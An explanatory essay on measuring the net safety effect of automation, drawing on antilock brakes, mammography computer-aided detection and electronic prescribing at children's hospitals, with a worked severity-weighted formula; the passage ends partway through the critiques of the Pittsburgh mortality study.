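# Measuring net safety when automation trades one kind of failure for another

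## What a net safety claim compares

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Kahane and Dang (2009) found in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that American cars with antilock brakes had 13 percent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals but 9 percent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. The overall rate of fatal crashes hardly changed because the gains and losses across all crash types roughly cancelled out.

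When a machine takes over part of a job, it often removes some of the mistakes people make and adds others that people did not make. The *net safety effect* is the change in total harm, counting both the failures removed and the failures added and giving more weight to the worse ones. Researchers have tried to measure it for car safety features, driverless taxis and the software doctors use to prescribe drugs. Developers now make similar safety claims about AI assistants, which advise a person who then decides, and AI agents, which act on their own, for instance by changing code or sending messages. A fall in one kind of accident is weak evidence for any such claim, because automation may have increased other kinds of harm.

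### The terms

A *failure profile* describes the ways a person or system goes wrong, how often each happens, and how bad it is. For example, a driver using a satnav misses far fewer turnings than one using a paper map, but once in a while follows the satnav onto a flooded road. The satnav user gets lost less often but isn't necessarily safer.

The *human baseline* is the rate of harm when people do the same work under the same conditions without the automation. For a robot lawnmower, that means injuries to people who push a mower over similar lawns. Injuries to gardeners in general would be the wrong figure, because gardeners also climb ladders and use hedge trimmers. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), from Virginia Tech, identifies the choice of an appropriate human comparison as a problem for the common view that a driving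 system is safe enough once it is safer than human drivers. Human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a sober, rested one. To measure the net effect, the baseline should reflect the people the automation replaces. A baseline that includes many drunk drivers would overstate the benefit of driverless taxis if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers, while a sober baseline would understate it if most passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

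*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or patients seen. A person who cooks every night will burn their fingers more often than one who cooks once a month, but may still be the more careful cook. Exposure matters in national statistics too. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that road crashes killed 44,525 people in the United States in 1976 and 39,345 in 2024. Deaths fell by only 12 percent, but Americans drove much further in 2024, so deaths per 100 million miles fell by 64 percent, from 3.35 to 1.20.

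A count of accidents is close to useless for comparing two systems unless exposure, such as miles driven, is also known. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the crash reports that US regulators collect from operators of automated cars, which don't include mileage. The paper extends the point to AI systems of every kind, because a model with more users will have more failures even if it is no less reliable. When mileage is not recorded, researchers sometimes estimate exposure from crashes that the feature under study should not affect, a method known as quasi-induced exposure.

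*Confounding* is a difference between the compared groups, other than the automation, that also affects harm. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one that sends them elsewhere, even if its surgeons are just as good. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for studies of driverless cars, gives the example of an automated car that drives only on city streets being compared with human figures that cover all roads, including freeways. Researchers can exclude the human freeway driving from the comparison. If the automated car does a little freeway driving, they can instead use the human crash rate on each type of road to work out how many crashes people would have had with the automated car's mix of roads. Both methods can correct only for differences that were recorded.

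A *process measure* shows how well people did the work, and an *outcome measure* shows what happened to the people it was for. In a restaurant kitchen, the share of cooks who wash their hands is a process measure and the number of diners who fall ill is an outcome measure. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists the share of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested as a process measure and the share of surgical patients who died as an outcome measure. Most published quality measures are process measures. Outcomes are closer to what everyone cares about, but they depend on many things outside the provider's control. They therefore need to be adjusted for how ill the patients already were, and AHRQ acknowledges that the methods for doing this are still developing.

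Error rates can fall without a similar fall in injuries. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a guide from the same agency's patient safety site, cites a pooled analysis in which electronic ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48 percent, but describes the effect on injuries from drugs as less clear. Many prescribing errors hurt nobody, perhaps because a pharmacist notices or the dose was only slightly off. A system that prevents mostly harmless errors will greatly improve the process measure while preventing few injuries.

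### The formula and a worked example

With these terms the net safety effect comes down to one line:

net change in harm = exposure × the sum, over all failure types, of [severity weight × (automated rate − human rate)]

The *severity weight* measures how bad one failure of that type is. A negative sum means less harm than before. Failures that only people produce lower the sum because their automated rate is zero, and failures that only the machine produces raise it because their human rate is zero.

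Suppose people and an automated system each do 100,000 tasks of the same kind. The numbers are invented.

| Type of error | Severity weight | Errors by people | Errors by the automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Serious | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| New type | 20 or 40 | 0 | 4 |
| All errors | | 110 | 39 |
| Total harm | | 200 | 160 or 240 |

If people make 100 errors with a harm weight of 1 and 10 errors with a weight of 10, the total harm is 200. The automated system makes only 30 and 5 of these errors, which reduces their harm to 80, but it also makes 4 errors of a type that people never made. The total is 240, worse than people, if each new error has a weight of 40, and 160, better than people, if each has a weight of 20. The number of errors falls from 110 to 39 in both cases. The break-even weight is 30, because the system reduces the harm from familiar errors by 120,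 which equals the harm from 4 new errors of weight 30.

Break-even weights are useful because people who disagree about the exact weight can often agree on whether it is above or below break-even. Here they need only decide whether one of the new errors is worse than 30 minor ones.

A rule that counts accidents leaves out all of this. According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, a condition it named a "positive balance of risk". The system in the table would pass a literal reading of that test at either weight.

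### Where the weights come from

Road safety analyses usually weight crashes by their cost in money. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, adds up medical bills, lost work, legal costs and similar expenses, and includes a value for lost quality of life. NCDOT, North Carolina's transportation department, puts a fatal crash at $12,894,000 in 2024 dollars and a crash that only damages property at $15,100. By these figures, one fatal crash outweighs about 850 property-damage crashes, so a device that prevented 500 of them and caused one extra fatal crash would do net harm. An older US table, in *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, works per injured person and counts a minor injury as 0.0028 of a death, a serious one as 0.0808 and a critical one as 0.6682.

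Only the ratios between weights affect whether a device counts as helpful or harmful overall. The US Department of Transportation raised its value of a statistical life (roughly, what it considers worth spending to prevent one death) from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. If every other weight had risen in proportion, no device would have switched from helpful to harmful, but changing the weight of a death relative to a broken leg could switch some of them.

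The weight of an error also depends on the safeguards between it and the person it might hurt. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) express expected loss as the probability that a system fails, times the probability that the failure turns into harm, times the average severity of the harm. The product of the last two factors is, in effect, the severity weight of an error. Suppose the new type of error in the table does 80 units of harm when it reaches somebody, and half of these errors do. The weight is then 40, and the system is worse than people. If a reviewer who looks for this error lets only a quarter of them through, the weight drops to 20 and the system is better than people, though it makes exactly as many errors as before. The formula has no human baseline to subtract, so by itself it can estimate how much harm automation does but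 not whether people did more.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

"Automation makes this safer" can refer to three different comparisons, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A net safety claim can compare automation with people working alone. A driverless taxi replaces the driver, so it makes sense to compare its crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo argue that because the system does all of the driving, researchers have to look at every kind of crash it has.

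Another comparison is between people with automation and people without it. An emergency braking system leaves the driver in place, so its safety depends on how often drivers who have it crash compared with drivers who do not. The "automated rate" in the formula is then the failure rate of the person and the automation together. It includes failures that neither would produce alone, such as a doctor accepting a wrong suggestion that she would never have thought of herself (*automation bias*), or a driver following more closely because the car will brake (*behavioural adaptation*). A program can diagnose better than doctors and still leave the doctors who use it no better off, if they overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have usually judged car safety features on the crashes they are designed for, frontal crashes for airbags and front-to-rear crashes for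 emergency brakes. This is sensible but incomplete, because judging antilock brakes only on collisions with pedestrians would have missed the crashes in which cars left the road.

The remaining comparison sets a new version of a system against an old one. It measures progress, and software developers make it all the time. If the old version does 300 units of harm and the new one does 240, the new version is 20 percent safer, but people who do the same work with 200 units of harm are safer still. Airbags went through both comparisons. Early designs injured some occupants, particularly those sitting out of position, and engineers improved them. Whether to have airbags at all was a separate question that depended on how many deaths they caused and how many they prevented. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates of 320 deaths from airbag deployment up to January 2009, and of 50,457 lives saved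 by frontal airbags between 1975 and 2017. The periods differ, but the gap between the figures is so wide that the mismatch hardly matters.

### Chance and small counts

The failures with the largest weights tend to be the rarest, and counts of rare events are imprecise. Suppose the 4 new errors in the table came from one trial. If researchers repeated the trial with the same system, they might see 2 or 7 by chance. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. For 4 events in 100,000 tasks, the standard calculation, which assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, gives a range of about 1.1 to 10.2 events per 100,000. At a weight of 20, the system breaks even with people at 6 new errors, which is well inside that range. The trial put the system's harm at 160 and people's at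 200, but even if every other number in the table is exactly right, the result is still compatible with the system being more harmful. If the trial had found no new errors, the interval would still extend to about 3.7 per 100,000.

Findings of "no effect" need the same reading. The near-zero result for antilock brakes in cars was an estimated 1 percent reduction in fatal crashes, with 90 percent bounds that ran from a 2 percent increase to a 4 percent reduction. An interval like this covers only chance, and does not widen if the automated cars drove on easier roads or half the human crashes went unreported. Scanlon and colleagues therefore ask researchers, in their checklist, to describe the sources of uncertainty left out of the calculation as well. They also urge caution about counting minor crashes, which are plentiful, and assuming that serious ones follow the same pattern, because the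 two often have different causes.

### The fields with the longest record

*Driver assistance* means features that warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels count only systems that do some of the driving on a sustained basis, such as adaptive cruise control. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Driver assistance in the broad sense includes both kinds of system.

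*Driverless operation* means driving by an automated system with no human driver in the vehicle, which is Level 4 on the SAE scale. So far, companies have run these vehicles in fleets, mostly for taxi service and freight, within areas and conditions they choose.

*Electronic prescribing* replaces the handwritten order. A clinician enters the drug, dose and frequency on a computer, which sends the order straight to the pharmacy. The case for it was strong from the start. PSNet cites a classic hospital study in which about 90 percent of medication errors arose when a doctor wrote the order or someone else copied it out.

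*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, checks or advice about a particular patient. It might warn that the patient is allergic to the drug on the screen, or suggest a usual dose. Hospitals generally build it into the ordering system, so studies of one often cover both.

Research on road safety and prescribing began decades before research on AI assistants or agents, partly because records of the harm already existed. The United States has kept a census of fatal road crashes since 1975, and NHTSA, its road safety regulator, has estimated the costs and benefits of vehicle safety standards for every year from 1968 to 2019. Hospitals keep records of prescriptions and patient outcomes. Developers began work on decision support more than 40 years ago, according to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), and after a 2009 law rewarded American hospitals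 for buying such systems, more than 90 percent of them had some form of decision support by 2017. The technology also spread unevenly, which gave researchers comparison groups without the automation. For years, manufacturers built similar cars with and without a given feature, and some hospitals still used paper after others had switched. Driverless taxis are much newer, but their evaluators could start from the crash records and methods already used to study earlier safety features.

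## Controlled tests and what happened in use

Antilock brakes and computer-aided detection (software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms) did well in controlled tests but disappointed when ordinary drivers and radiologists used them.

### Antilock brakes on the test track

Few drivers brake well in an emergency. Some press too gently and take too long to stop, while others press so hard that the wheels lock and the tyres slide. A car with locked front wheels keeps going straight however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin. With antilock brakes, the driver only has to press hard and keep pressing. When a sensor detects that a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second.

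Between 1988 and 1991 NHTSA ran emergency stops in Ohio with 12 cars and 2 light trucks, switching each vehicle's antilock system on and off. Kahane and Dang report that no vehicle swung sideways in 494 straight-line stops with the system on. With it off, vehicles swung in 72 of 88 stops on a wet and very slippery road sealant, and in 11 of those they turned through more than 45 degrees. The system shortened the typical stop by 14 percent on wet asphalt and concrete and by 5 percent on dry concrete. It also let drivers steer round a bend or change lanes during a panic stop. But it made stops on gravel 28 percent longer, because locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps to slow the car.

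In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for cars, including a requirement for antilock systems. The drivers in the controlled tests of these systems were experts who knew to press the pedal firmly and steer gently, but an ordinary driver in a panic might do neither. None of the tests began with the car already sliding.

### Antilock brakes in the crash records

By 1994 enough cars had antilock brakes for NHTSA to study real crashes. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) compared the last two model years of various cars before they had antilock brakes with the first two model years after. Kahane used fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads as the measure of exposure, because antilock brakes seemed to make little difference in them.

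Cars with antilock brakes had 463 fatal run-off-road crashes, only 7 percent more than the 431 among cars without them. But they also had fewer of the dry-road collisions, 858 against 1,021, which suggests that they had been driven less. Adjusted for that difference, fatal run-off-road crashes were up 28 percent. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were down 27 percent, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads were down 24 percent, and the total hardly changed. In 1996 NHTSA put off any antilock requirement indefinitely.

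Kahane and Dang's 2009 evaluation had ten times as many cases, 38,251 cars in fatal crashes between 1995 and 2007. It compared 60 models just before and just after they gained or lost antilock brakes. To stand in for exposure, it used a control group of cars that were stationary or moving slowly, cars hit from behind, and cars whose drivers were not at fault in a collision on a dry road.

Air bags confounded the comparison, because many models gained them at about the same time as antilock brakes. If an air bag saves the only person who would have died, the crash drops out of a database of fatal crashes, and an analyst who ignored this would credit the brakes. Kahane and Dang therefore counted some crashes in cars with air bags as more than one. A head-on impact that killed only a belted driver counted as 1.33 crashes, since without air bags there would have been a third more of them. This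 correction alone cut the apparent benefit of antilock brakes, across all the fatal crashes they might affect, from 2.7 percent to 0.9 percent.

The table uses the corrected counts. The cars with antilock brakes had 6 percent more control-group crashes than the cars without them, so each expected count is the count for the cars without antilock brakes, increased by 6 percent.

| Type of fatal crash | Expected | Actual | Difference | Estimated effect of antilock brakes (90% bounds) |
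|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran off the road | 5,082 | 5,435 | +353 | +9% (+3% to +15%) |
| Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 1,789 | 1,596 | −193 | −13% (−20% to −5%) |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | 6,512 | 6,306 | −206 | −4% (−8% to +1%) |
| Other | 1,287 | 1,205 | −82 | |
| All except control-group crashes | 14,670 | 14,542 | −128 | −1% (−5% to +3%) |

The percentages are slightly larger than the counts imply because Kahane and Dang adjusted for a few cars in the group "without" antilock brakes that had them and some in the group "with" them that did not.

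Cars with antilock brakes had 353 more fatal crashes of one kind and 481 fewer of the others. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where the system is most likely to activate, fatal run-off-road crashes rose 34 percent (bounds of 20 and 50 percent). Every crash in the table was fatal, so the severity weights are roughly equal, but different people died. A 1996 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that cars with antilock brakes were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in ones that killed anyone else.

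Antilock brakes show a net benefit when milder crashes are included. Cars with the brakes had 6 percent fewer police-recorded crashes of all severities (4 to 8 percent). Kahane and Dang valued the crashes avoided, for cars and light trucks together, at roughly $9.3 billion in 2006 dollars before discounting, assuming that the brakes had no effect on deaths or on injuries worse than minor. A 1 or 2 percent rise in deaths, which their data cannot exclude, would offset some of that benefit.

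Kahane and Dang counted cars hit from behind as controls, but antilock brakes may cause more of these crashes, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, estimated that on wet roads antilock brakes cut the risk of running into the car in front by 32 percent and raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30 percent, though the second figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. If antilock brakes do cause more of these crashes, the method overestimates how much the cars were driven and makes the brakes look safer than they are. The error is probably small, because cars with antilock brakes had only about 2 percent more control-group crashes per registered vehicle.

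### Why more cars left the road

Nothing on the test track had suggested that this would happen, and NHTSA spent years looking for the reason.

One possible explanation was that drivers used antilock brakes incorrectly. The brakes make a noise and shake the pedal when they activate, and a driver who takes this for a fault may release it. Others may pump the pedal, as people used to do with ordinary brakes. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA, many drivers misread these signals, and 18 percent did not know whether their car had antilock brakes. From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers taught the public to "stomp, stay, and steer". The timing fits this explanation, since the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28 percent before the campaign and 9 percent over the years that followed.

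Around 2000, several studies found that the increase was no longer statistically significant, and safety experts largely concluded that the problem had gone away. Kahane and Dang point out that these studies were small and did not correct for air bags. Most of their estimates for run-off-road crashes still showed some increase, and with so few cases even a real increase could fail to reach significance. The larger 2009 dataset showed that some of the increase had persisted, in newer cars as well as older ones. Poor pedal use may explain why the effect shrank, but there is little direct evidence that it explains the remaining increase.

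Models that later lost antilock brakes also had more fatal run-off-road crashes with the brakes than without, by 13 percent. In these models the newer cars were the ones without antilock brakes, so the difference is harder to explain by carmakers having made models sportier when they added the brakes.

Another possible explanation was *behavioural adaptation*, such as driving faster because the brakes seem better. Smiley and Rochford had found signs of this in a 1991 experiment with 80 drivers on a closed course, where people who had practised hard braking with antilock brakes drove faster than those with ordinary brakes. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (2001), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues looked for the same effect on public roads. They measured speeds from highway bridges in Ohio with a laser gun and used number plates to find out which cars had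 antilock brakes. Among 7,464 vehicles, those with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 mph and those without averaged 69.5. After the researchers accounted for the site, the wetness of the road and the age of the car, the type of brake made no significant difference to speed.

A year later, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months each (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, 2002). The drivers had antilock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for the other, and did not know the study was about brakes. Their speed, following distance, steering and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. Drivers under 26 went about 3 mph faster than those over 40, so the method could detect large differences, but 12 people are too few to reveal a small one. The antilock system activated only 17 times, mostly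 on bumps, rough surfaces or sharp turns, and at most one or two activations were panic stops.

Together, these studies indicate that a large change in everyday highway driving is unlikely. They provide much weaker evidence about driving on wet bends at night, or about the minority of drivers who take the most risks. The highway study covered only daylight traffic on divided roads, and it acknowledges that reckless or drunk drivers might adapt even if average drivers do not.

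Drunk driving had become a leading explanation. Harless and Hoffer (2002) found that between 1993 and 1995, drinking drivers with antilock brakes had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. Kahane and Dang repeated the comparison on their own data and at first found a similar pattern in run-off-road crashes, with a 54 percent increase for drinking drivers and a 1 percent decrease for sober ones. But the result depended on a control group of drinking drivers that fell from 272 crashes without antilock brakes to 205 with them, which, taken literally, would mean people drink less when their car has antilock brakes. When they used a single control group for everyone, the increases were 9 percent for drinking drivers and 2 percent for sober drivers. On wet, snowy or icy roads, the increases were 26 and 23 percent, so drinking cannot be the main explanation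 there.

The remaining possible explanation was steering. When a driver brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply, a car with ordinary brakes will usually skid straight ahead, while one with antilock brakes will turn and may leave the road. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, tested this by moving a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers on a track. The drivers braked and steered, sometimes too much, but few left the road. On wet pavement, those with antilock brakes crashed less often.

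Evidence from light trucks gives the steering theory some support. Many of these trucks first had antilock brakes only on the rear wheels. Rear-wheel systems help prevent spins but do not let the driver steer while braking hard. Kahane and Dang found no rise in fatal run-off-road crashes with these systems. When manufacturers moved to four-wheel systems, run-off-road crashes usually went up. In cars, the largest increase was in crashes where the car's side hit a tree, pole or other fixed object, which suggests that the car was already rotating. Hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering could start a spin.

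Kahane and Dang offered this only as a possibility and wrote that they had no convincing explanation for the increase. The benefit to pedestrians is also puzzling, because it appeared on dry roads, where antilock brakes make the least difference, and not on wet ones. Trucks with rear-wheel systems also killed fewer pedestrians, although those systems generally lengthened stops. Perhaps drivers brake harder for pedestrians when they no longer fear a skid, in which case behavioural adaptation saved lives.

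### How stability control outweighed the added failure

Electronic stability control deals directly with cars that start to spin. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and when the two diverge it brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. Unlike antilock brakes, which work only when the driver brakes, it can act before the driver has noticed any danger.

A 2007 NHTSA evaluation found that adding stability control to cars that already had antilock brakes reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent. Antilock brakes alone had raised these crashes by 9 percent, so a car with both systems has about 30 percent fewer of them than a car with neither (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). Together, the two systems reduce all fatal crashes by 15 percent in cars and 27 percent in light trucks. Kahane and Dang warn that the stability control figures are early ones, based on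 crashes up to 2004.

NHTSA required stability control on all new passenger vehicles from September 2011. Every such system on the market included antilock brakes, so the rule in effect required both. The combination was clearly better than having neither, so by then it mattered much less why antilock brakes had sent cars off the road. The antilock brakes may still cause some crashes.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

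Radiologists miss some cancers that are visible on a mammogram. Computer-aided detection analyses the image and marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to review (NIH, 2007). The radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. American regulators approved the software in 1998, and Medicare was paying for it by 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (2023), radiologists used it on 74 percent of mammograms in 2008. It was an older kind of software than the deep learning systems that researchers later tested in randomised trials.

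*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears. A reader who recalled everybody would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so a tool that makes readers more suspicious can easily raise sensitivity while lowering specificity.

The usual controlled test is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of images and the researchers already know who had cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. Thirty-one of the women had cancers that were found after radiologists had originally read their mammograms as clear. With the software, sensitivity on these difficult cases rose from 32.2 to 42.1 percent, but recalls of healthy women also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent.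 *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014) used 20 readers and 100 sets of images. Sensitivity rose from 81.1 to 84.3 percent among breast specialists and from 75.4 to 78.0 percent among trainees.

In the 2003 study, a quarter of the women had cancer. The software raised sensitivity by ten points and recalls by seven, which meant about two extra recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer found. The trade is much worse in ordinary screening, where only about 5 or 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. The same changes in the radiologists' error rates would produce about 130 extra recalls there for each extra cancer found. Even that figure is too low, because the cancers in the test were ones that somebody had already missed, and the software has less to add when the radiologist would have found the cancer anyway.

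In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues studied screening in practice at 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, covering 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms. Seven facilities began using the software during that time. Their sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but their specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and their biopsy rate rose by 19.7 percent. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with the software, up from 4.15 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these figures amount to one more detected cancer and about 600 more false alarms in every 20,000 mammograms.

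The gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant either. It came largely from detecting more carcinoma in situ, according to MDedge's medical news report *computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*. Carcinoma in situ is abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never would. Finding it benefits patients less on average than finding an invasive cancer, so the gain should count for less than an equal gain in detecting invasive cancers.

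Those results came from only seven facilities, where radiologists were new to the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) addressed both limitations. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was 91.6 percent with it and 91.4 percent without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The software was not assigned at random, so the facilities that used it might have differed from those that did not. But 107 of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower when they used it.

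*Automation bias* could explain how a tool that points out cancers might make a radiologist miss more of them. If readers come to treat an unmarked image as clear, they will look less hard at the cancers the software has missed. In the 2003 reader study, the software marked only about half the cancers. It marked 10 of the 11 that reviewers judged the original reader should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs.

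For *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, along with the software's output. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers later saw the same images without the software. The readers who had the software caught fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the cancers without a correct mark. The two groups were different people, recruited for separate studies, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. The study is good evidence that the software can mislead readers, but not of how often it does, because the test set contained far more software failures than a radiologist would normally meet.

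### What a controlled test leaves open

A controlled test can establish that a mechanism works. Antilock brakes keep a braking car straight and steerable, and nothing in the crash records contradicts that. But NHTSA's engineers chose the surfaces and drivers for their tests, just as the mammography researchers chose the proportion of women with cancer. To estimate a net safety effect from such results, researchers also need to know how often each situation occurs in real life and how people respond.

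Studies can combine random assignment with ordinary use, but few have. Evans describes an experiment in Munich in which taxi drivers were randomly given cabs with or without antilock brakes for their normal work. The two groups crashed about equally often but in different ways. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent, so the brakes probably reduced total harm.

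*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial, reported more favourable results for the software than the American records had. It found that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. The human baseline in the American studies was a radiologist working alone, while in this trial it was two readers.

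## Before-and-after studies of electronic prescribing

Most of the evidence on electronic prescribing comes from hospitals that compared their own records from before and after they stopped using paper orders. Comparing a hospital with itself has advantages, because the building, the neighbourhood and most of the staff stay the same. But the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods, good or bad, are counted as effects of the software.

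A hospital that buys ordering software often reorganises other things at the same time. Its patients may also change, for instance if it opens a heart surgery unit and starts to admit sicker children. A short follow-up may cover only the months when staff are still learning the system, or a single winter of chest infections.

Existing trends can also make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose deaths start at 12.0 per 1,000 admissions and fall by 0.1 every month for three years. If the hospital introduces software that has no effect on deaths halfway through, deaths still average 11.15 per 1,000 before the switch and 9.35 after it, an apparent improvement of 16 percent.

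Adjusting for how ill the patients were cannot separate the software from a new pharmacy policy that began in the same week.

### Three children's hospitals

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial electronic ordering system throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order entry system*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the system had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals, who often need urgent treatment. Of the 548 children who arrived after the switch, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier death rate.

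Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no increase in deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit. In 2010, Longhurst and colleagues reported that deaths had fallen after Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to electronic prescribing in November 2007.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
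|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | All children in intensive care | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Number of patients | 1,394 before, 548 after | 2,533 in total | 80,063 discharges before, 17,432 after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% (39 deaths) | 4.22% | 1.008 per 100 discharges |
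| Death rate after | 6.57% (36 deaths) | 3.46% | 0.716 per 100 discharges |
| Unadjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 2.4 (1.5 to 3.9) | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.6 to 0.9) |
| Adjusted result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 3.28 (1.94 to 5.55) | Actual deaths fell from 0.98 to 0.77 of the expected number, not significant | 20% fall (0.8% to 40%) |

The odds of death are the number of patients who died divided by the number who survived. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds were higher after the switch. The unadjusted ratios are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

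Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Pittsburgh result. Sicker patients don't seem to explain it either, since adjusting for the recorded differences between patients made the increase larger. According to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), the association also remained when the researchers compared matching five-month periods. That comparison helps account for seasonal effects, because the five months after the switch ran from autumn to early spring, while the months before it covered a whole year.

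Seattle's intensive care unit admitted only 284 transferred children during the study. Their death rate fell from 9.6 percent (12 deaths) before electronic prescribing to 6.29 percent (10 deaths) after. Because there were so few deaths, the confidence interval for the unadjusted odds ratio is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.5. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with anything close to a tripling of the odds of death.

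A study from Montefiore Medical Center in New York had a similar result. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) reports 29 deaths among 917 children in intensive care before the switch and 9 among 374 after it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.57. That entire interval is below Pittsburgh's, so the Pittsburgh result is probably not typical of ordering by computer.

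Stanford's interval only just excludes no effect. The hospital's press release, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), put the benefit at 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. Scaling that number to the interval gives a range from one or two fewer deaths to about 70 fewer.

### Why deaths may have risen in Pittsburgh

Before the switch, Pittsburgh's doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way. The new computerised order entry (CPOE) system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, report that doctors also spent several minutes entering an order that they could have written by hand in seconds. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's authors, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that doctors might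 need 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care. While the pharmacist had an order open, the doctor could not add another.

The hospital had also moved its drugs. Nurses used to take what they needed from a dispensing machine near the bed, but now a nurse had to activate each order on the computer and then wait for the central pharmacy to process it. Doctors and nurses spent more time at screens, which sometimes froze, and less time watching the child.

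All of these would delay treatment, which could plausibly kill a child in shock. But the study could not show that delays caused any deaths. The researchers warned that their design "precludes any statements regarding cause and effect," as quoted in The Hospitalist.

Critics replied that the hospital's other changes could explain the deaths. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*, listed five changes that happened together: ordering by computer, the ban on orders before patients arrived, the central pharmacy, the greater distance between doctors and nurses while doctors wrote orders, and new roles for staff. Longhurst, Sharek and colleagues (2006) published a letter under the same title in the year their own hospital at Stanford began its project to install a computerized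 ordering system.

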